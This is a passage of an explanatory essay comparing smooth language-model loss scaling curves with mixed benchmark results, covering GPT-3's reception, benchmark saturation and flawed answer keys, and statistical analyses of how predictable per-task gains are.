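# Weighing mixed benchmark results against smooth scaling trends

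## What do loss curves and benchmark scores each measure?

Researchers track the progress of language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, with two kinds of measurement. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers build larger models and train them on more data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or software bugs to repair. Benchmark results look much less smooth. A new model often sets records on some tests and falls short on others, even when its loss, or its score on an index that combines many tests, is close to the trend.

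The best-known early case of mixed benchmark results is GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 sometimes rivalled the best earlier systems, even though they had extra training on the task and it did not, but that it struggled on other datasets. Interpreting such results depends first on what loss curves and benchmark scores each measure.

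### Loss and the scaling law

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a next word given probability 0.25:

−ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

Loss is the average penalty for a model's next-word predictions over a large body of text, measured in nats, and lower is better. The penalty for a single prediction is 4.6 nats if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.01, and zero if it gave that word a probability of 1. An average of 1.39 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of picking among four equally likely words each time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which guessing uniformly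 at random would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts loss, or another measure, from model size, data or computing power. The usual form is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate A, B, a, b and E from the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. The A term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the B term is the loss added by having finite training data.

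Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power, and that each doubling of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) then trained over 400 models, fitted the formula above, and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

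Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusion, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It predicts 2.00 for Gopher, an older model with four times the parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The predicted losses differ by only about 0.03, but Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in score, though the link is loose.

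The gap looks trivial partly because E, the loss floor, makes up more than nine-tenths of both predictions. Nobody observes E directly. The original constants put Chinchilla about 0.23 above this floor, and the refit puts it about 0.16 above, a sizeable disagreement about how much further the loss could fall.

The formula is also only approximate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it works well in the middle of the range but becomes inaccurate when model size and data are badly out of balance, because it treats the two as independent. On their own training runs, the average error was 0.8% inside the range of the fitted data and 5.2% on three much larger runs. An error of 5% is large when the part of the loss that training can still reduce is under a tenth of the total. Adding one exponent that ties size and data together cut the error on the larger runs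 to 0.7%.

A model's loss depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so a loss of 1.97 from one laboratory and 1.90 from another may not be comparable. The scaling law also describes a model at the end of pre-training, when it has only learned to predict text. It has no term for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning on tasks.

### Floors, ceilings and the useful middle

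Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, but the useful range is narrower than 0 to 100. Guessing scores about 25% on an exam with four options per question. MMLU is such an exam, so Chinchilla's score of 67.5% is about 57% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

The top of the range is harder to locate because benchmark answer keys contain mistakes, so a model can lose marks for correct answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) notes that benchmark makers freeze their answer keys at release and that later benchmarks copy the errors. Land used a statistical check across 114 models and seven benchmarks to find wrong answers in the keys. Of the 200 items the check ranked as most suspicious, 95% did have wrong answers.

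Coding tests have the same trouble, but worse. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests that decide whether a proposed fix passes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models could still score above 84%, because they had seen some of the solutions in training and passed tasks that were close to impossible on the information given.

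OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. The second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Scores can still exceed 70%, because "broken" includes tests that are too lax as well as too strict. The best models had already reached 80.3%.

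Between floor and ceiling, equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in score. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, models the expected score as an S-shaped curve, which passes through 50% where a model's capability equals the test's difficulty. It compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's capability scale, whose curves differ in steepness:

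| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Near the middle of ARC-AGI's range, a five-point gain in capability raises the score by 23 or 24 percentage points. A gain from 165 to 170 would raise it only from 98.4% to 99.4%, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could hide. WeirdML separates models of similar capability less sharply but stays useful over a wider range of capability, because going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

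Many benchmarks in current use no longer separate the top models well. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score the benchmark seems to allow. They compared the spread of the top five scores with the expected sampling error and found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks hid them.

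Saturation in this sense does not depend on how models compare with humans. Models can all pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another, or they can bunch together well below it. The rows in a table of wins and losses can therefore carry very unequal amounts of information, and a narrow loss on a saturated benchmark provides almost no evidence.

### What "state of the art" compares

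The state of the art on a benchmark is the best result reported so far for any system. A column of such results beside a new model's scores usually combines scores from several systems, because different systems hold the records on different tests. The column can be mistaken for the scores of a single rival.

Suppose one older model scores 90% on a reading test and 60% on a mathematics test, and another scores 60% and 90%. A new model that scores 85% on both sets no record, but its average is ten points higher than either older model's. So missing the state of the art on half of a set of benchmarks is a weaker criticism than it sounds, and beating it on all of them is more impressive.

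Luck can also inflate the top score. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a public contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. Each entrant has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 90% right. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does is 0.18, and the leaderboard would then show a score that reflects no real ability. The highest of many observed scores is, on average, higher than the best competitor's true ability, and the top scorer tends to do worse on new questions.

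The coin example exaggerates the size of the problem for language models because it uses only twenty questions. With 3,000 questions and 1,000 independent systems whose true accuracy is 90%, the top score would typically be a little under 92%. Real models also learn from overlapping data and make overlapping errors, which shrinks the effect further. So luck probably accounts for a point or two of a record score on a large benchmark, which matters when the new model missed the record by one point.

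### Level, slope and profile

People ask at least three questions about a mixed record, often without separating them. They ask how good the model is now (level), how fast models of its kind are improving (slope), and where the model is strong and weak (profile).

Wins and losses on individual benchmarks mainly show a model's profile, meaning where it is strong and weak. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate index scores for software engineering and mathematics, each calculated only from benchmarks in that field. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model can lead some benchmarks without a correspondingly high overall score because the overall score reflects performance across many tests. A highly specialised model can rate poorly on it while being excellent in its own domain. Judging a model's overall level therefore requires deciding which tests count and how much, and simply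 counting wins gives every test equal weight.

Measuring a slope requires a series of models over time, and a single release supplies only one point. Raw percentages are also a poor measure of slope. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, while those on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six. This makes progress in programming look about seven times faster on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of that difference probably comes from the tests, since scores started near the bottom of the range on SWE-Bench Pro and near the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified.

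*General capability*, an essay on the missing y-axis in charts of AI progress, explains the difficulty by comparison with temperature. A step from 1°C to 2°C is the same size as a step from 2°C to 3°C, so rates of warming make sense. Benchmark percentages also have equal steps, but the ability people care about has no agreed unit, so equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability. Losing on four tests is therefore not enough to show that progress is slowing, because that conclusion also depends on how scores relate to ability and how ability changes over time.

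### Two kinds of aggregate

When people contrast a smooth trend with mixed benchmark results, the trend may be in loss or in a capability index. Each is a single number that combines many results, but the kinds of results they combine are very different.

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Each token counts equally, so the final digit of a sum counts as much as a comma. The average can hide mixed results across different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a model more than twice its size, on a collection of texts from many sources. They measured loss per byte so that differences in how the models split text into tokens would not affect the comparison. Chinchilla predicted the text better on 14 of the 16 sources with results for both models, but worse on mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

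A capability index is roughly an average over benchmarks. The best-known one, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes, uses 41 benchmarks and estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together from the table of scores. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the index uses the scores of finished models, it includes gains from post-training that the scaling law leaves out. It is also affected by the floors, ceilings and faulty answer keys of its component benchmarks, and by the choice of which benchmarks to include.

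The loss curve and the capability trend are smooth in different ways. Loss falls smoothly as model size and training data increase, so a developer can predict a point on the curve before paying for the training run. Epoch AI calculates its capability index without using computing power or release dates, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found a roughly straight line when it plotted estimated capability against time. That line reflects how quickly the whole industry has improved its products, through larger models, better data, new training methods and whatever else worked. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. The figure for models without that ability is 6. A developer could move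 a model from the slower line towards the faster one through post-training alone, without changing its place on the pre-training loss curve.

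## Why did people read GPT-3's mixed results in opposite ways?

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and two bloggers who knew the field well soon drew opposite conclusions from it, though both had the numbers mostly right. One, nostalgebraist, found the paper disappointing, largely because the benchmark scores were so ordinary. The other, Gwern, found the model alarming, largely because loss was still falling as expected from the scaling trend at 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2.

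### The scores and the curve

OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. OpenAI tested it mainly by few-shot prompting, which means writing out some solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, adding an unsolved one, and letting the model continue the text. This does not change the model's parameters. Most of the record-holding systems had a large advantage because their developers had fine-tuned them, which means training a model further on examples of one task, often thousands.

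These few-shot scores, in percent, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | GPT-3 | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | near 0 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | near 0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | varies | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a text that need counting or arithmetic | near 0 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
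| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Decide whether one statement implies or contradicts another | 33 | 34.0 | 50.7 |

The rows are not all independent, since WiC is one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. On TriviaQA, the record-holding system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory.

The paper's appendix gives a state of the art for 35 tests, if each direction of translation and each part of SuperGLUE counts separately. Few-shot GPT-3 beat it on five. Two of those were translation into English from French and from German, where the researchers doubted that they had found the real records. Another was PIQA, a test of everyday physics, where 29% of the questions overlapped with the training data. That leaves LAMBADA and TriviaQA as clear wins. (LAMBADA overlapped with the training data too, but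 taking out the affected passages moved the score by less than half a point.)

Loss, by contrast, improved smoothly with scale. The researchers plotted loss against computing power for the eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with only 100,000 parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' power law held for another two orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure at the end. An average over 42 benchmarks also rose steadily with model size, although the researchers warned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

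### The case for disappointment

In *GPT-3* (2020), a post subtitled "a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist first complained that making GPT-2 bigger was no fundamental advance. GPT-2 had already shown that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, could do surprising things when made much bigger, and by 2020 everybody knew that.

The scores did not make up for it. GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on only a few of the many tasks, and it did not do especially well on SuperGLUE, which researchers had created because transformers had made the previous standard test too easy. In the paper's own comparison, GPT-3 averaged 71.8% on SuperGLUE, while a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older transformer about 500 times smaller, averaged 69.0%. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on only four of the eight tasks.

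The paper presented few-shot prompting as a kind of learning, and nostalgebraist doubted that much learning was going on. On SuperGLUE, one solved example helped a good deal and further examples helped little. The appendix gives an average of 58.2% with no examples, 68.9% with one and 73.2% with 32. But on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, further examples also helped a good deal. The score rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64.

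The arithmetic tests bothered nostalgebraist most. The researchers showed GPT-3 50 solved sums before each question, and nobody who can add needs 50 examples. If the model had learned ordinary addition from its training text, the examples could only have indicated that the task was addition. Working out the rules from the examples would have been a remarkable general reasoning ability, which the paper didn't claim. The scores favour the first explanation, since GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50.

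One experiment did impress nostalgebraist. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle", and asked for a sentence using each one. This sort of task had been hard for earlier systems, but GPT-3's answers were all at least plausible. However, the researchers tried only a handful of words and never computed a score, while they ran full evaluations on around 40 tasks that nostalgebraist thought duller. Gwern similarly complained that GPT-3's scores on standard tests wouldn't lead a reader to expect the jokes and stories it could write. Both thought the benchmarks missed what was interesting about the model, but they disagreed about what else the paper contained.

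### The case for the trend

Gwern's argument first appeared in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and grew into a long essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. For Gwern the news was that the trend had not broken. Earlier large models, of up to 17 billion parameters, had looked to Gwern like a sign that returns were starting to diminish, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size and its loss was where the curve predicted:

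L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the total computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With this exponent, every tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about 10%.

That is a modest return for ten times the money, so the argument depends on small reductions in loss being valuable. Gwern argued that they are, based on the order in which a model learns. It picks up the frequencies of letters first, then words, then grammar, and each of these lowers the loss a lot because it helps with nearly every prediction. The remaining mistakes are of fact, logic and consistency, which matter to a reader but affect few predictions. Gwern estimated that a model that always matched "he" or "she" correctly to a name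 would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable because a model can only get them by understanding what the text is about.

The strong scaling hypothesis follows from this. It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, training larger and larger versions will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict so much varied text. Gwern had never found the argument convincing in the abstract, because the method might need more text than exists, or the models might use all their capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it suggested that the method worked at a size somebody could afford.

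This argument hardly depended on GPT-3 setting records on every task. "Does it set SOTA on every task? No, of course not," Gwern wrote. Gwern took GPT-3's scores as a minimum because the model had a 2018 design, was tested with weak prompts, and split up text in a way that made arithmetic harder.

Part of the essay rests on a mistake, though. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% cut might bring. But the 3.3 is in bits (a base-2 logarithm) and the 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter, and even that compares losses on different collections of text. The mistake exaggerates the improvement between the two models but doesn't affect the scaling curve. If anything, correcting it makes the projection bolder, because Gwern's next step, a thousandfold increase in computing power, would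 cut the loss by 28%, slightly more than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### The same method at different sizes

A gap between GPT-3 and a fine-tuned record holder mixes two things, the size of the model and the way people used it. It is a fair measure of level. In 2020, anybody who needed one task done well and had the labelled data was usually better off fine-tuning a smaller model, and nostalgebraist was right about that. For slope, the useful comparison keeps the method fixed and varies the size, and the paper's appendix allows this for every task. These are few-shot scores again, in percent:

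| Benchmark | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| DROP | 25.6 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| WiC | 53.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |

(SuperGLUE and WiC differ slightly from the first table because only the largest model took the official test. These figures come from the practice questions.)

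SuperGLUE and DROP were two of GPT-3's clearest losses, but scores on both improved with each step up in model size. SuperGLUE gained 6.9 points and then 6.3, so GPT-3's 17-point loss to the record holder didn't show that scaling had stopped working. Still, these gains were not very encouraging for anyone hoping that few-shot prompting would beat fine-tuning. At about six points for each thirteenfold increase in size, a model would have needed to be roughly a thousand times larger than GPT-3 to match the fine-tuned record.

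People had already misjudged the trend on LAMBADA by relying on one small gain. Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers noted that doubling model size had improved the record by only 1.5 points, and argued that adding more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 18 points, though not all of that came from size. With no examples it scored 76.2%, 8 points above the record, and the other 10 points came from examples that made clear the answer should be a single word.

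WiC and ANLI are harder for Gwern's side to explain. WiC scores show no visible trend with model size. The largest model scored 55.3% on the practice questions but only 49.4% on the official test, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers had also tried several phrasings of the WiC question, which may have inflated the practice score. Scores on ANLI's second round barely changed with model size. On its third round, every smaller model stayed close to chance, but GPT-3 reached 40.2%, nearly halfway from chance to the record. Addition accuracy rose from almost zero to perfect over the same range of sizes in which the loss curve showed no unusual change.

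Nobody could have predicted any of this from the loss curve. When asked in the essay's question-and-answer passage what larger models would learn, Gwern answered "I don't know" and added that, as far as Gwern knew, nobody else did either. Gwern did guess, by eye, that WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. Lukas Finnveden later extrapolated the paper's benchmark scores more systematically. The trend made it likely that larger models would improve at something, which is a much weaker claim than that they would improve at WiC.

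In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (signed nost, 2021), nostalgebraist raised another problem, with using few-shot scores to judge how fast a skill improves with model size. A prompted model has to infer the task before it can do it, and when it infers the wrong one, the score understates its ability. Larger models are also better at inferring the task, which accounts for some of their higher scores, so the scores overstate how fast the underlying skill is growing.

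Translation shows how large the effect can be. GPT-3 scored 21.2 for French into English with no examples and 39.2 with 64 (on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations). It can't have learned French from 64 sentences. The essay describes experiments by another researcher, janus, who found that without examples the model often didn't attempt a translation. WiC may be an extreme case. Its questions have two possible answers, so a model that didn't know them could get about 50% by guessing, but with no examples all eight models scored exactly 0%. The fault was probably in how the researchers posed the question.

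Loss avoids this problem because the model was trained to predict the next word, so there is no instruction to misunderstand. The loss curve is therefore better evidence of how quickly models improve with scale, though it doesn't show how well they do on particular tasks.

Much of the remaining dispute comes from what each writer expected beforehand. Gwern had expected the curve to bend and so learned a lot when it continued, while someone already sure that it would continue learned little and could reasonably ask what else the paper had to offer. The remaining question is whether that confidence was justified in May 2020, and nostalgebraist later made some concessions on this point.

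### What each of them kept and withdrew

In a later review of the 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, still holding that the paper had focused on matching BERT when it could have looked for things no earlier model could do, and that its discussion of learning from examples had confused people. But nostalgebraist said that calling it about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable that year was "just wrong, even as hyperbole". The jump in size was larger than any before it, and the result was worth knowing even if it was nothing especially new. nostalgebraist still believed that large transformers were fundamentally like small ones, but admitted to having been too confident and to having mistaken this view for a settled consensus.

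The other big concession was about few-shot prompting. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use it in practice and that OpenAI was only illustrating the model's properties. Then OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through that kind of prompting. This weakens the comparison with fine-tuned systems even as a measure of level. A model that does fairly well on dozens of tasks from a written request is a different product from one that does very well on a single task after a developer has collected data for it, and a table of records doesn't measure that difference.

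The 2021 essay had already judged the GPT-3 paper separately from the model. If a fine-tuned BERT-Large could match few-shot GPT-3, nost argued, then either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added almost nothing, and prompting could not show which. Notes added that November revised some of the essay's claims. A better method of adapting GPT-style models had made them competitive on SuperGLUE with BERT models of similar size, which points to the first possibility, though nobody had yet published such a test on a model as large as GPT-3. The essay had also said that sudden improvements with scale were very rare, with arithmetic the only known example. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, then showed two more, both at around 100 billion parameters.

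One forecast in the essay was that larger models would be useful but banal, and not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. This now seems wrong, because later models can fix most of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. But those models also had extensive post-training, so their results don't show what size alone would have achieved.

In May 2022, Gwern concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling curves had still not bent, and that researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 now called its results obvious. In 2020, Gwern had thought it useful to aim for trillions of parameters. But after Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers were making models too large for their data, Gwern predicted that parameter counts for standard designs would stop rising.

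The refitted formula from Besiroglu and colleagues shows roughly how much this mattered for GPT-3. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the limited number of parameters adds about 0.06 to the loss, and the limited amount of data adds about 0.13. Ten times more parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.03, while ten times more text would have lowered it by about 0.07 using a similar amount of computing power. The formula's constants come from a different collection of text, so the comparison between parameters and data is much more informative than the individual numbers. Still, a reader in 2020 who concluded from the smooth curve that the best approach was to build the largest possible model would have been wrong, even though the trend was correct.

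Gwern's more specific forecasts from 2022 had mixed results, and notes added to the page since then assess several of them. Gwern had expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but the success of ChatGPT changed the companies' minds within a year. Gwern calls this the most important wrong prediction. A forecast that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately misleading images remained unproven in 2025, partly because researchers had lost interest in the question. Gwern had also predicted that somebody would eventually work on generating music, and two companies did.

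## Why is the average steadier than its parts?

GPT-3's average over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, while its WiC scores showed no trend and its addition scores shot up. People who have since tried to forecast benchmark scores have usually found averages fairly predictable and many individual tasks much less so. This is in good part because unrelated ups and downs tend to cancel in an average. But some ups and downs affect many tasks at once, and averaging does not remove those.

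### Finnveden's extrapolations

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden plotted the few-shot scores of all eight GPT-3 models against their loss. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each so that guessing counted as 0 and the best plausible score as 1, and extended the trends to lower losses with straight lines and S-shaped curves. Most categories improved at similar rates. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI.

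The S-shaped curves were tested on two later models. For the test on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, Finnveden fitted the curves to GPT-3's scores alone. For the test on OpenAI's GPT-4, Finnveden added PaLM's scores.

| New model | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading | Text completion, pronouns, factual questions |
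| GPT-4 (2023) | ARC (school science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande, DROP |

Both times the average landed on the trend. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden called this amusing but put little weight on it, because how much each benchmark counted was arbitrary.

The test was also looser than it sounds. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and training data, and GPT-4's position on the chart came from an outside estimate of its computing power. For PaLM 2, Google's next model, the plausible range of computing power spanned a factor of 3.6, and the average fell slightly above trend at one end of that range and slightly below it at the other. Training methods had also improved since 2020, so merely matching the old curve was arguably a little disappointing. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on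 only four of the 20 or so benchmarks. Still, the misses went in both directions and roughly cancelled.

### Does a task that improved fast keep improving fast?

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance took published scores on individual tasks for a small, a medium and a large model. Vance compared each task's gain from small to medium with its gain from medium to large. If some tasks are easy for language models and others hard, the tasks with big first gains should also have big second gains.

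A task's gain at one step mostly didn't predict its gain at the next. When PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, the first gain explained 4% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.04). The correlation was about zero for Gopher on BIG-Bench and on the separate subjects in MMLU, and also for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. Among the smallest Gopher models, it was negative.

Gwern objected in the comments that the method would hide almost any pattern in noise. Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. A task's score depends partly on which questions its makers happened to write and partly on chance in the model's training run. Gwern wrote, "You don't have 'n = 62', you have 'n = 1'," meaning that comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence however many tasks it covers.

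Vance reran the Gopher data in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The correlation was still zero. Few of the MMLU scores were above 90%, so ceilings had little effect there either. Vance's better reply was that very noisy scores should make the correlation negative, as they did in a simulation with 60 invented tasks. For the correlation to be zero, noise would have to cancel out a real tendency, and Vance doubted that this would happen every time.

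### Forecasts from longer records

A year later, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used many more models, with 36 sizes from 11 designs, spanning a factor of about 100,000 in computing power. The researchers hid the scores of the larger models, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden scores. Forecasts across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by an average of 6 percentage points for overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

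Forecasts for single tasks were less accurate than forecasts of the average across tasks, but more than half had errors under 10%, and they clearly beat both chance and the simple rule of predicting each task's past average. A minority of tasks, particularly multiple-choice ones, had much larger errors. The typical single task was therefore fairly predictable, and averaging mainly protects a forecaster from occasional very large errors. Neither kind of forecast worked well from weak models alone, because those models' scores had hardly started to rise.

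Epoch AI concluded that earlier analyses had found no predictability because they looked at too few models. Other work with long records is consistent with this. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on about 56,000 BIG-Bench results. It explained over 95% of the variation in results they had removed at random, and 86% when they removed a whole family of models on a whole set of tasks. These tests mostly involve filling gaps in a table, which is easier than forecasting a bigger model's results, and the predictor did worse on larger models.

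Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to Vance's in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a small network to predict a task's accuracy for the rest of a training run from its accuracy over the first 20%. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, a version given only past accuracies predicted better than the usual curve fitted to loss, even though the researchers supplied the curve with the true future loss. So a task's past progress can be a good guide to its future progress, at least within one training run and with many measurements. Vance studied far bigger jumps, up to fortyfold in model size, with only one measurement at each end.

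### How a real trend can give a correlation of zero

A simple model shows what Vance's test could and couldn't detect. Suppose each task has its own pace, so that its true score rises by the same amount at each step, and let V be the variance of that amount across tasks. Suppose also that every measured score contains an independent error with variance s². Then, for each task:

first gain = true gain + error in second score − error in first score

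second gain = true gain + error in third score − error in second score

Each gain has variance V + 2s². The true gain appears in both lines, which adds V to their covariance. The error in the second score also appears in both, but with opposite signs, which subtracts s². Therefore:

correlation = (V − s²) / (V + 2s²)

The correlation is 1 without noise and −1/2 with only noise, so Vance was right that very noisy scores should give a negative correlation. But it is zero when V = s², even though every task has a steady pace.

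The negative pull is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary measurement to follow an unusually high or low one. If V = s² and a task's first gain was 12 points above average, then on average 4 of those points come from a faster pace, 4 from bad luck in the first score and 4 from good luck in the second. At the next step, the task gains the 4 points of pace again but loses the 4 points of good luck in the second score, which is now the starting point, so its expected second gain is average.

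The cancellation also does not have to be exact. With 60 tasks, chance moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction, so anything between −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to tell from zero. The formula gives values in that range whenever V is between 0.4 and 2 times s². Because V can vary fivefold within those limits, a run of near-zero results is much less of a coincidence than Vance supposed. PaLM's R² of 0.04 means the correlation was either 0.2 or −0.2. If it was positive, as one commenter thought, V would be 1.75 times s², so real differences in pace would be larger than the noise in a score even though the measured correlation was close to zero.

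There is a rival explanation, though. Perhaps the measurements are good and the tasks really do speed up and slow down from one step to the next. If true gains have variance V but are unrelated between steps, the correlation is:

correlation = −s² / (V + 2s²)

With V = 36 and s² = 1 this is −0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 60 tasks. Two successive gains therefore can't show whether the paces are steady but hidden by noise, or erratic but measured accurately. Better measurement would help a forecaster a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

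A fourth model would help show whether paces are steady. The gain from the first model to the second shares no score with the gain from the third to the fourth, so noise can't create a negative correlation between them. The two gains should correlate at V / (V + 2s²), or 1/3, if paces are steady and V = s², and at zero if gains are unrelated between steps.

Another way is to measure the noise directly. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) rescored models at many points near the end of training, when little real improvement is left. Over the last 30 saved versions of a model with a billion parameters, scores on ARC's harder questions varied by up to 1.7 points. That is small, but many of the MMLU subjects in Vance's data have only about 100 questions, and small tests are noisier. Across 30 benchmarks, the noisier ones tended to have larger forecasting errors, with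 noise accounting for about 43% of the variation in error. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that single-task accuracies vary considerably between saved versions, particularly for small models. Noise is clearly part of the explanation, but these figures leave plenty of room for other causes.

### Tasks that take off at different times

Several commenters on Vance's post suggested another possible explanation, that progress on each task follows an S-shaped curve. If so, a task whose score has just risen sharply may have little left to gain, and one whose score has hardly moved may be about to improve quickly.

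Here are five invented tasks with no noise at all. Their curves have the same shape and differ only in where the midpoint falls:

| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 98 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 88 | 98 | 38 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 50 | 88 | 38 | 38 |
| D | 2 | 12 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

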